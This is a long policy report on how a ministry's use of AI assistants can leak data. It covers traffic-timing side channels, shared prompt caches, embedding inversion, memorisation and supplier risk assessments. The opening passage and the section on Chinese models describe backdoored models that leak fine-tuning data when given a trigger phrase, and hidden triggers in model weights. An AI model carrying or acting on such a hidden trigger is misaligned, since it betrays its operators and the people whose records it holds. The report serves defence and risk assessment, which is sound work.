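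A prepared model is hard to detect in advance. The ministry could ask it, in various wordings, to repeat its training questions and see if it does so unusually well. This test worked when the secret instruction was an ordinary English request. But when the researchers used the nonsense phrase "abc ijk xyz" instead, the phrase recovered 36% of the questions, while an English request recovered only 6%, close to the 5% it recovered from a model with no backdoor. Fine-tuning for longer sometimes made the leak worse. Adding random noise during training, a method called differential privacy, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful.

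The attack depends on the model being trained to predict the questions, so the ministry could set its training software to train it to predict only the answers. That should remove most of the risk, though replies that quote the letters would still leave some. Or the ministry could skip fine-tuning and use retrieval, which leaves the letters in a store with access controls.

The experiment is strong evidence that a developer could do this, but it provides no evidence that any has. The same risk exists with an American model or a copy modified by an unknown volunteer. A model with no backdoor can also leak training data. With a more detailed English request, the researchers recovered about 9% of the questions from such a model, compared with 40% from a model prepared to respond to that request. A ministry that fine-tunes any model on private letters should therefore keep the fine-tuned model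 confidential.

### Is a Chinese model a risk on the ministry's own machines?

Some officials and researchers think that running a model locally resolves concerns about data. A policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that anyone can run open-weight models outside the developer's app or online service while keeping ownership of their own data. NowSecure gave companies similar advice after criticising DeepSeek's app. On this view, Chinese intelligence law gives the Chinese state little access to the data of users who run models locally, and a downloaded Chinese model may even expose less data than a hosted American one.

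Others treat the model's origin as a risk wherever it runs. The House Homeland Security Committee argued in a joint report in November 2026 that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". People who hold this view worry less about a secret connection to Beijing than about behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. *Sleeper Agents* and the fine-tuning attack both support this concern. A developer can hide a trigger in the weights, and nobody can yet rule one out by inspecting the model's 671 billion numbers. A Chinese developer would find it hard to refuse if the state asked for such a trigger.

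The two sides are partly answering different questions. Local hosting removes the developer's access to prompts, provided that the files are safe, the model runs locally and the surrounding software cannot send data out, but it does not control what the model writes. If the ministry's assistant only displays summaries to a caseworker, a hidden trigger could make a summary misleading but could not send the file to anyone. If the assistant can send email or write code for a public website, hidden behaviour could matter a great deal. It is then fair to consider the developer's motives, though limiting the tools would help with any model, including one that has no hidden behaviour but follows malicious instructions in an applicant's letter.

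A model's origin is also a rough guide to its behaviour. Tristan Mendès France, a French writer on digital culture, collected more than 4,400 answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing from models that European companies offer. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM, as offered by the French developer Mistral, gave propaganda or refused to answer 47% of the time in English and 64% in Chinese. Offering the model through a European company had clearly not removed the political slant from its answers. But Mistral's own model, Mistral Medium, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, and never in French or English. This is one writer's test, and it covers the opinions in the models' answers, not whether the models send data to outsiders. It suggests that a ministry should test the model it plans to use, in the languages it will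 use, whatever the developer's nationality.

In October 2026, officials confirmed to Politico that the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre were both testing Chinese open-weight models. According to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the research centre runs the models on its own secure computers as part of a wider study that includes American and European systems. It has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences.

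The research centre needs no such permission because the weights are public, so it can test the Chinese models without their developers finding out what it asks. Closed American models are harder to test privately. CAISI had to send its questions for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to cloud services, where the operator could in principle see them.

Secure computers make sense under either view of origin, so the arrangement does not show which one the Commission holds. The Commission says it has no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work. Neither body has published results, and a Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the research centre's tests. Stanciuc also reports that the two bodies are building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy and health can try AI tools on mock networks. A mock network would be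 a good place to watch for unexpected connections from the software around a model, but testers would discover a hidden trigger there only if someone happened to set it off.

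## What outsiders can infer from traffic, timing and stored vectors

Encryption stops the network companies that carry the ministry's prompts and answers from reading them, but these companies can still see the timing and size of each data packet. Researchers have shown that this can be enough to work out a conversation's topic. Other customers of the AI service, and the company that stores the ministry's search index, can also recover more information than a buyer might expect.

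### Packets that follow the words

Most services stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens to the user's screen as soon as the model produces it. TLS encrypts each piece separately, and the encrypted piece is normally as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes. If the fixed part is 100 bytes, "tax" travels as 103 bytes and "appeal" as 106. An observer who subtracts 100 bytes from each packet's size gets the length of the token or group of tokens inside.

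In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn these token lengths back into likely sentences in the style of the assistant under attack. The model accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%. The team demonstrated the attack on traffic from ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. The method recovers answers, not prompts, but a summary of an asylum application reveals a good deal about the application.

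Services that send several tokens together hide the individual lengths. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could still tell if a conversation was about a chosen topic. They used 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each phrasing 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) on packet sizes and the time between packets, and tested them on 20 phrasings excluded from training.

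The researchers scored the classifiers on how many target conversations they caught and how few false alarms they raised. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. DeepSeek's R1 was about equally exposed on DeepSeek's own service (99.4%) and on Microsoft's (99.9%). Google's Gemini models were less exposed, at 82% to 84%, and two of them sent about 55 tokens at a time. But grouping tokens is not always enough protection. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about four at a time, and the classifier still scored 99% on them.

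### Rare topics and false alarms

A high score in a test does not mean that an observer could find one sensitive conversation among thousands of ordinary ones. What matters to the observer is precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic:

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1−π))

Here π is the share of all conversations that are on the topic. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of those that the classifier flags. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of other conversations that it flags. The table is for a classifier that flags half of the conversations on the topic (TPR = 0.5) and an observer who watches a million conversations. The ministry's 2,000 staff, each making 15 requests a day, would produce that many in 34 working days.

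| Share on the topic | False-positive rate | True hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |

A classifier that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 sounds accurate, but it would bury 50 real hits under 1,000 mistakes.

McDonald and Bar Or project that for 17 models an observer could catch at least 5% to 20% of target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that these are projections from limited test data. For several models, the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that are actually on the topic) drops from 100% to 10.5% with no values in between. A single false alarm among about 2,340 ordinary conversations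 would produce that drop, so each test probably contained about that many. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could still have an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 1 in 800, which would reduce precision to about 4%. So although the study strongly supports the finding that the traffic carries a signal, it is only weak evidence that anyone could pick out one conversation in 10,000.

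An observer interested in the ministry may not need to. The last row of the table shows how much easier the job is on a line that serves one specialised unit. Repeated flags on the same person would also be more convincing than one.

### Padding, and later attacks

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure cloud in October. Other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Azure now add random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar. On one Azure model this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the attack no longer practical, though it is judging its own fix. It may be right, because a slightly worse classifier can raise far more false alarms when the topic is rare.

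Padding by the big developers may not protect a product built on their models. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of building an AI application and found full defences in only one. A firm that builds on someone else's model often cannot change how the answers are sent, and the ministry's casework supplier may be in that position.

The NetEcho attacker signs up as an ordinary user of the same application, asks it thousands of questions and records the resulting traffic. The attacker then compares the victim's traffic with these recordings to find the most similar conversations. A language model writes a conversation that would fit the victim's packets and refines it over several rounds. In tests on medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. The average success rate was 95%, but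 this counts any reconstruction that was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so it does not mean that the attacker could read nearly everything.

Servers can also leak information through the methods they use to speed up responses. In speculative decoding, a server guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the guesses that the main model confirms, so predictable text arrives in bigger bursts. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes how an internet provider or a compromised router could use these bursts to recognise a user's question. According to the summary in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, the attack picked the right prompt from a list of 50 over 75% of the time. Accuracy fell to 24% for one of the four decoding methods tested when the researchers made the model's answers more varied, which is still above the 2% expected from random guessing.

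In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic from 60,000 exchanges with ten models. A classifier that used only the answers' packets identified which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code, 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. When groups of AI agents worked together on a task, traffic from one agent was enough to identify the task, out of ten possibilities, 67% to 78% of the time. These conditions favour the attacker because every exchange belonged to a category that the classifier already knew, and the observer knew where each exchange began and ended.

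A telecoms company, a state with access to its cables, or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network could mount all these attacks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists the practical constraints. The observer needs a place on the route to capture traffic, has to train classifiers separately for each provider, and only ever gets a probability as an answer. None of these studies reports an attack on real users, but that is not very reassuring, because an observer who only copies packets leaves nothing for the victim to find. The ministry could turn streaming off so that staff receive each answer all at once, which would leave an observer little more than the answer's total length and the time it took.

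### A cache shared with strangers

Another customer of the same AI service could test guesses about the ministry's prompts without seeing its traffic. Many providers cache their processing of recent prompts so that they can reply faster when a new prompt has the same opening. If all customers share this cache, an attacker can send a prompt with a guessed opening and time the reply. A fast first token suggests that somebody recently sent the same opening.

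Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to see whether one account's prompts could speed up replies to another account. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used a second account to send a prompt that shared the first 95% of those letters. They compared the second account's reply time with times for entirely new prompts. Nobody else would have sent the same random letters, so a consistently faster reply had to result from the provider caching the first account's prompt.

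Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which had a cache that all customers shared. At two of the seven, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the shared cache served a model used for search, not a chat model. A single timing was much better than a guess but not conclusive. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as separating customers' caches or correcting their documentation.

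The team could not reconstruct a prompt it did not already know. An attacker would have to guess one token at a time, and after one wrong token, nothing later can match. Each guess also goes into the cache, so repeating a measurement may detect only the attacker's own first attempt. The method works better for confirming a guess about a long text that is mostly standard. Suppose the ministry's decision letters give the applicant's name in the first line and continue with pages of fixed wording. If the attacker guesses the right name, the whole letter matches, and if not, almost none of it does.

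The attacker would also need the supplier's standing instructions, which come before the letter in the prompt, but another customer of the same casework product would send them automatically. At the time of the audit, OpenAI and Anthropic said they shared cached chat prompts only within one customer organisation. This common safeguard may not protect the ministry if the supplier sends all its customers' prompts through a single account, because the AI developer may then treat those customers as one organisation. The ministry would have to ask the supplier how it separates its customers' prompts.

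Timing reveals less when the server is busy. On an undefended test server, *Mirage* (2026) reports scores of up to 0.99 for telling cached prompts from new ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When only the first token was delayed, the rhythm of the later tokens still gave a score of 0.90. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured a score of only 0.65 on a server that real people were using, and as low as 0.53 with more traffic added. Tests on quiet machines therefore probably overstate the danger, though Abu Bakar does not recommend relying on a busy server for protection.

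The reliable fix is simply to add the customer's identity to the cache lookup. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), these attacks work because the server looks up cached text by its wording alone, and the added identity stops one customer's guesses from matching another's prompts. Gu and colleagues used only their own accounts and invented text, and none of the later papers describes a theft from real customers.

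### Rebuilding text from a search index

An embedding model is a program that turns each passage in the ministry's retrieval store into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers whether the passage is a line or a page. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a user who asks about "refused visas" can find a letter that mentions only "rejected entry permits". A vector database stores these lists and searches them quickly, and many organisations rent one from an outside company.

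An attacker can turn stolen vectors back into words, though buyers may assume otherwise because the numbers look meaningless. A 2023 method called vec2text does this with two models. The first guesses the text. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that produced the stolen vector and compares the two vectors, and the second model uses the difference to correct the guess. After several rounds, the method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly in the best setting tested.

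*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. It ignored capitalisation when counting exact matches.

| Embedding model | Health-related requests recovered exactly | General requests recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
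| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health texts were short requests to a chatbot, not patient records, and many may have had stock openings such as "What are the symptoms of". Passages in a real store are usually much longer, which probably makes exact recovery harder. Elaasar and Lopes also did not measure how often the method gets names and numbers right, which would matter most to a ministry. But an intelligence service would not need every word, and even the inexact reconstructions were generally close to the originals in meaning.

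The attack also takes little computing power. Training it against OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, using public web text. The attacker has to know which embedding model the ministry used and be able to send text to it, as any paying customer of a commercial model can. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a newer method, Zero2Text, that needs only access to the embedding model, without special training or leaked examples of the victim's text.

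One proposed defence multiplies every vector by a secret number, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo this by scaling all the vectors back to a standard length. Adding random noise makes reconstruction harder, but too much would make searches worse because noise distorts the meaning the vectors carry.

A ministry should therefore treat vectors as copies of the documents behind them, giving them the same classification and access controls and deleting them when it deletes the file. This matters most when a supplier offers to keep the documents at the ministry and hold "only the embeddings". The database host could then try to rebuild the text, and so could a thief who copied the database or a state that ordered the host to hand it over. Many products store the readable passages next to the vectors, so an attacker wouldn't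 need to rebuild anything. The published reconstructions all come from researchers, but a host that tried this on its own copy would be very hard to catch.

### Records that a model has memorised

Fine-tuning can leave another copy of official records in the model's weights. The Tsinghua researchers showed that a dishonest developer could extract fine-tuning data from a model it had prepared in advance. Even if the developer is honest, a model may repeat details that appeared often enough in that data.

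In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a personal detail must appear in training data before a model can reproduce it. They fine-tuned four small models, with one to two billion weights each, on about 83,000 examples. These included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between one and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that came just before an address or number in the training data and checked whether it completed the text correctly.

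Google's Gemma-2-2B produced 46.9% of the details that appeared five times in its training data and 88.1% of those that appeared ten times. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B produced 16.4% and 64.4%. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of the details repeated ten times but 61.7% of those repeated 50 times. In a separate test with 50 of these details, Gemma-2-2B produced none that had appeared only once.

By this measure, a citizen who wrote to the ministry once is much safer than a lawyer whose phone number appears under hundreds of letters. The comparison is rough, because the experiment repeated identical examples, while the lawyer's number would appear in many different letters. The test also favoured the attacker, who knew the preceding text. The models had been trained to fill in missing private details, unlike a model trained to draft replies.

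Noor and colleagues used LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA highly resistant to this sort of extraction. The two results may be compatible, since Noor and colleagues also recovered very little from text that appeared only once or twice in training. LoRA is probably a reasonable precaution for varied records, but it does not protect details that recur. Keeping personal details out of the answers that the model learns to write is not enough either, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) shows that models can memorise details that appear only in the training questions.

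Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, stopped the leak in these tests. The researchers recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way. However, some models became much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, where guessing among the three possible answers would get 33%. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell less, from 87% to 74%.

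Anyone who can query the fine-tuned model could try this, as with the Tsinghua attack. A company that hosts the model can make as many attempts as it likes without the ministry noticing. Noor and colleagues planted their own test data, and their paper reports no real case of a government model revealing records this way. Before releasing a model, the ministry could use their method by adding invented phone numbers to the training letters at different frequencies and checking which ones the model reproduces.

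## How officials assess the risk

The ministry's caseworkers already have the document assistant because it arrived in an update. Before officials decide whether to leave it switched on, they have to find out what it sends, who receives the data and how much harm could follow. Guidance varies between countries, but the steps follow much the same order. NCSC-IE's *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) presents most of them as questions for officials. Ireland released these voluntary guidelines on 30 June 2026 together with a national risk assessment, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI guidelines set out for public-sector adoption* (2026).

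### The steps, applied to the ministry

1. List the AI functions. The casework product has the assistant, and the staff's phones, browsers and word processors may have AI features too. NCSC-IE asks for a record of every model, software library and connector, with its version and owner.
2. Map each data flow. Officials write down what leaves, what triggers it and which address receives it. The summary button sends case files to the model endpoint, while opening the product sends telemetry somewhere else.
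3. Grade the data. The right grade is the highest that the function can reach, which may be well above that of a typical file, and combinations of files may need a higher one.
4. Identify the recipients and their owners. Officials look for the company that runs each address, its subprocessors, and the countries that can give those companies orders.
5. Rate the likelihood and the harm of a leak on each path.
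6. Choose controls, such as switching off a feature or narrowing what it can search.
7. Decide who accepts the remaining risk. This should be a senior official who answers for the data, because the project team wants the tool to go ahead.
8. Reassess after any change to the product, its settings or its suppliers.

The European Parliament switched off the AI features on lawmakers' tablets while its technicians were still working out how much data went to AI companies, according to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026). The Parliament could do without those features, but a body that depends on the supplier for its email and documents has a harder choice.

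### A supplier that would not name the countries

The Scottish Police Authority and Police Scotland, the force it oversees, were planning to move their email and documents to Microsoft 365. The files would include details of victims, witnesses and suspects, and British law restricts sending such police data abroad. A body assessing Copilot would need the same information from Microsoft as the Authority and the force did.

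Police Scotland asked Microsoft in October 2024 for a list of subprocessors and documents on its data flows. According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft refuses to divulge data flows to Police Scotland*, Microsoft took more than a month to reply, and police staff could not find the answers in what it sent. Microsoft declined to say where some subprocessors were located, calling this commercially sensitive. It later said it did not have to disclose confidential compliance documents, and pointed the force to material on its website.

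The Scottish Police Authority (2025) examined its use of Microsoft's services in a data protection impact assessment, which it later released under freedom of information law. Microsoft would not say which countries it might process the data in, and its list of subprocessors included some in China. The authority wrote that it would probably have rejected any other bidder that refused such information. But it thought it was unlikely to find another supplier with a similar service, and leaving Microsoft would have meant using a different service from Police Scotland, whose IT systems it shares.

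In May 2025, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advised that if the authority could not find out which subprocessors Microsoft would use, it should assume Microsoft would use every one on its list and choose safeguards to match. This lets officials complete a map of data transfers when the supplier withholds information, but the map shows only the worst case. It includes China whether or not any police file goes there. Computer Weekly later reported that Microsoft could process policing data in more than 100 countries, and a map that large does little to help officials decide which transfers to worry about.

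The regulator also found gaps in the authority's own work. The authority had suggested encrypting the data and holding the key itself, but had not explained how this would work or examined the product's security settings in any detail. It could have done much of this without Microsoft's cooperation. The regulator said that it had too little information to judge whether the plan was lawful, and that the authority did not have to eliminate every risk before going ahead. When Computer Weekly asked, the authority was not yet using Microsoft 365 in the cloud.

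### Putting numbers on likelihood and harm

A common method is to score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The ministry's telemetry is certain to leave (5) but would usually do little harm (2), so it scores 10. A foreign legal order for a month of stored prompts seems unlikely (2) but could do great harm (5), so it also scores 10. The ministry can block much of the telemetry at its own network, but not an order that a foreign government sends to the supplier.

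The score for the legal order is also much less reliable, because states keep such orders secret. The true likelihood might be anywhere from 1 to 4, which would put the score between 5 and 20. Officials should therefore record how confident they are in each score, so that readers can tell a guess about secret orders from a measurement of network traffic.

National risk assessments do not give likelihoods either. NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) draws on a literature review and on surveys and interviews with public bodies. It lists the assets at risk and the main threats to each. The list includes logs, telemetry and suppliers' support access, which a buyer might overlook. The assessment illustrates the threats with real incidents and with invented scenarios, such as attackers altering a diagnostic tool so that it leaks patients' records. It leaves each public body to rate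 the risks for its own systems.

Six of the twelve people who answered the Irish survey were very concerned about supply chain risk from AI vendors, and five were very concerned about data leaking through the use of AI. Only two listed unclear vendor processes among their difficulties. Twelve replies are weak evidence of what Irish officials worry about, and these figures do not measure how often data leaks.

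*What should we know about AI risks?*, a chapter in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's 2026 public report, lists five types of risk: data leaks, faulty training, cyberattacks, misinformation and manipulation. The service warns that an AI system may use what staff enter and reveal it to outsiders who prompt it skilfully. One of its examples is from 2023, when Samsung employees typed trade secrets into a chatbot.

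For leaks, the chapter's summary of countermeasures recommends keeping classified information out of training data, restricting access and monitoring the model's outputs. These measures mostly suit leaks through the model's behaviour. Monitoring outputs would not reveal that an engineer at the supplier had copied the prompts. The service's broader advice is to enter only the personal data a task needs and to replace names with codes. This helps against both kinds of leak because it leaves less for any recipient to read. The chapter describes no case in which a foreign state obtained data through an AI supplier.

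### What each kind of evidence can establish

Officials usually begin with a questionnaire to the supplier. It is cheap, and it may be the only source on how long the supplier keeps prompts and which staff can read them. But the supplier decides how much to disclose, and the terms it uses can mislead. For example, the category described in Microsoft's *Required service data* covers content as well as diagnostic data, though an official could take the name to mean only technical readings.

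Suppliers also help to write the assessments. Microsoft's Copilot template saves a small agency a great deal of work, but an agency that only fills in the blanks will tend to consider the risks Microsoft thought of and describe them as Microsoft does.

Officials check company registers, shareholder records and lists of subprocessors to establish which states could give a supplier orders. These ownership checks do not show who can log in. Microsoft is American-owned, for example, but engineers in China were helping to maintain the Pentagon's cloud. A check also goes out of date when the supplier changes owner or hosting company.

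European and British law require a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. Officials must set out the purpose, data, recipients and safeguards. The assessment is about risks to people, so it can leave out secrets that contain no personal data, such as next month's list of factories to inspect. Privacy-Web's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* (2025) notes that the Dutch government's assessment of Copilot does not cover business-sensitive or secret information.

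Officials may also rely on an assessment of a system other than their own. Computer Weekly reported in 2020 that nearly 30 British police forces had introduced Microsoft 365 without completing their own assessments, relying largely on a central one. A central assessment can describe the product, but not how each force has configured it.

Specialists can inspect a tool's code instead of relying on the supplier's description. They can read the source code, which is the text programmers write, or, with more effort, take apart the binary, which is the version the computer runs. NowSecure took apart the binary of DeepSeek's iPhone app. Inspection can uncover a function that never ran during a test. But inspectors can examine only the code they have, and only one version of it, and most of a hosted assistant's code stays on the supplier's servers. With an open-weight model, they can read the serving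 software but cannot rule out a trigger hidden in the weights.

Captured network traffic is the best evidence of what data leaves a device. Testers route the device's traffic through a computer they control, decrypt it, and record what each feature sends and where. The consultancy Privacy Company tested Microsoft Copilot this way for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that the consultancy found 208 types of telemetry event, more detail than most questionnaires would produce.

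Traffic tests miss data sent by features that nobody used during the test, as well as reports that the software sends only after a crash. They also can't show where the data goes after it reaches the supplier. To learn that, someone has to question the supplier, as the South Korean regulator did with DeepSeek.

In a penetration test, the ministry pays specialists to attack the system. They might find that one caseworker can open another's files, or that a planted instruction makes the assistant load a picture from an outside address. Testers look for access that nobody intended, so they will not normally report a supplier's engineer who has a valid login, or a host with a contractual right to store prompts. They also need permission to attack a supplier's servers, and a cloud company may let them test only the part that the customer rents.

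None of these methods lets the buyer observe what happens on the supplier's servers. Once a prompt arrives there, the buyer depends on the supplier, or on an auditor with access, to know whether anyone has copied, read or deleted it. Bait links like Dragos's detect only the readers who click on them.

### Two published defence ratings

The British Ministry of Defence uses Textio, an American AI writing assistant, to improve its job adverts. The ministry's public record of the tool, *MOD: Textio* (2024), lists 2,556 registered users and says that all recruiting managers must use it. Textio holds users' names, job titles and email addresses on Amazon's servers in the United States. The ministry acknowledged that a breach could identify defence personnel but rated the risk low, because Textio stored little sensitive data and had strong safeguards. The ministry's experts had reviewed and approved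 the company's service agreement, security policy and procedures for handling risks and incidents.

The low rating is plausible because the ministry writes job adverts to be published. The staff list is more sensitive, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to write convincing emails to defence managers. The published evidence for the safeguards comes from Textio. The record repeats the same paragraph about Textio's security in its sections on maintenance, data access and impact assessment, and that paragraph mentions no test by the ministry.

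According to the record, Textio uses GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to generate text, but the suppliers listed are Textio and two Amazon services. The record also does not show which company runs the model or whether that company keeps the text.

The ministry had limited means of checking the software for itself. A defence minister told Parliament in January 2025 that the department was "not privy to the specific programming" of Textio, which it had used for several years (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). He was answering a question about bias, but without access to the code, the department could not inspect it for leaks either.

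The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) allows all personnel to use Copilot Chat, the free version of Microsoft's assistant, with information up to RESTRICTED, which ranks below CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET. The free version cannot search the force's document stores, so it has access to far less than the paid version would, but staff can upload files to it.

In an assessment dated 28 May 2025, the force's reviewers rated the risk "low to moderate". They relied on Microsoft's statements that it does not train its models on prompts, that uploaded files stay in the user's own storage, and that web searches send only keywords, without the user's identity. They also asked for clearer ownership and stronger controls as soon as possible.

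The reviewers acknowledged that their evidence was weak because they had relied largely on information that Microsoft publishes online. They warned that the force's settings might differ from the ideal ones Microsoft describes, and advised the force to check its own controls before going further. The force's user guide also mentions a security risk assessment, so officials may have run tests that they did not release.

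The force's October 2025 guidance told staff that Copilot Chat strips sensitive and identifying information from their queries before searching the web. This was more confident than the assessment of the reviewers, who had listed the unclear limits of that process as a vulnerability. A keyword such as the name of an operation can itself be sensitive, and a soldier who trusted the guidance might not think to leave it out.

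### Britain's public records and independent tests

The Textio record exists because of Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began in 2022 and became mandatory for government departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. Each organisation first had to map all its tools within that scope, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025).

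If the imagined ministry were British, its assistant would probably need a record, because it summarises letters from the public for officials who then make decisions. Using Copilot to summarise internal meetings does not require a record, even though that text may be more sensitive and may go to a similar endpoint. The standard is meant to explain decisions to the public, so it does not cover every way data can leave.

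Departments can also withhold details on the same grounds as under freedom of information law, including national security and commercial interests. If a department could not confirm that a tool exists, it publishes nothing. Some secrecy is justified because a full plan of a defence system would help an attacker. But an outsider trying to trace a leak would need the details that departments are most likely to keep vague, such as the architecture and data sources. The policy tells departments to use the commercial exemption sparingly and to warn suppliers about publication when inviting bids.

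The published records cover only part of what the government uses. In November 2025 a minister, Murray, told Parliament that there were just over 36 records (Murray, 2025, *Public Sector*). In February 2026 he said that no single system counted every AI tool in central government. He also said that the standard is a policy, not a law. It works mainly through spending controls, under which a team must promise to publish a record before it receives money for a tool. An assistant that arrives in a routine update may need no new money, so this check could miss it.

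Independent testing is even patchier. An MP asked whether the technology department had assessed the use of independent security checks and red-team tests, in which specialists act as attackers, when public bodies buy AI. The reply of 11 June 2026, in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described standard security terms in government contracts and a European AI security standard that Britain had helped to write. Independent assessors examine the government's most critical systems through the GovAssure scheme, and red teams have tested some critical systems. The government was still considering how to arrange checks on individual products. The reply mentioned no general rule that an AI product must pass an independent test before a department buys it, so an ordinary AI tool for casework might never undergo one.

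### The ministry's completed table

The ministry's officials have sent a questionnaire, captured traffic from two test laptops and paid for a penetration test. Their table has one row for each path that data can take. The "Confidence" column shows how sure they are that they know who can read the data.

| Channel | Data exposed | Who can read it | Evidence available | Confidence | Remaining doubt |
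|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent to the model | Questions and passages from case files | Casework supplier, AI developer, any company that forwards requests | Contract, subprocessor list, bait links | Medium | A company that forwards text without saying so |
| Stored prompts and logs | The same text, for 30 days or longer | Casework supplier, AI developer | Supplier's answers | Low | Whether deletion happens, and who reads flagged text |
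| Telemetry and crash reports | Device details, habits, perhaps parts of letters | Casework supplier, makers of its software libraries | Captured traffic | High for the first recipient | Where the data goes next |
| Browser extensions | Anything on the screen | Extension makers | List of installed extensions, code inspection | High on managed laptops | The next automatic update |
| Connectors | All mail and files that the token covers | Casework supplier, or a thief with the token | Ministry's own permission settings and access logs | Medium | Theft of tokens from the supplier |
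| Search index | Copied passages and vectors | Company that hosts the database | Contract, settings, penetration test | Medium | Copies made by the host |
| Remote support | Anything the engineer's account can open | Supplier's and cloud company's staff | Supplier's answers, some access logs | Low | Who is giving the commands, and from where |
| Size and timing of traffic | Likely topics of conversations | Network companies, anyone tapping the line | Published experiments | Low | Whether anyone is watching |

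Legal compulsion has no row of its own because a state can use it on any path where a company under its jurisdiction holds the data or can get it. The officials would therefore add to each row the countries that could compel a company on that path.

Officials are least confident in their assessments of stored prompts and remote support, which depend on what happens inside other companies, and of traffic analysis, where an observer would leave no trace. The ministry could send less data or ask for logs of each support session. More testing on its laptops would not help much with any of these three risks.

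The director responsible for the case files then decides how the assistant may be used. She might accept the telemetry once the supplier has turned off crash reports, and allow the assistant for routine applications from firms. She might keep it away from appeals, which contain medical and family details, until the supplier provides the support logs. Her decision should state which doubts she has accepted and when she will review them.

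### Keeping the assessment up to date

A test result applies only to the version and settings tested. Urban VPN's extension began copying conversations with AI assistants after an automatic update, so an inspection a month earlier could have found nothing wrong. A hosted product can change without an update on a ministry's machines.

New Zealand's assessment of Copilot Chat described models hosted by Microsoft. Seven months later, Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models in Copilot by default for many customers. The force's published documents do not show whether the change reached its free version, but reviewers should recheck their map of data recipients after a change of this kind.

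NCSC-IE gives a worked example of routine checks. Its imagined department has 500 staff and a browser-based assistant that receives only what they type or upload. The department bars case files and personal data, and tries the assistant with a small group for four weeks before giving it to everyone. Each month, staff review the logs and check that no update has reset the department's opt-out from the supplier training on its text. They also test significant updates from the supplier. Checking the opt-out takes little effort, but it doesn't show whether the supplier complies.

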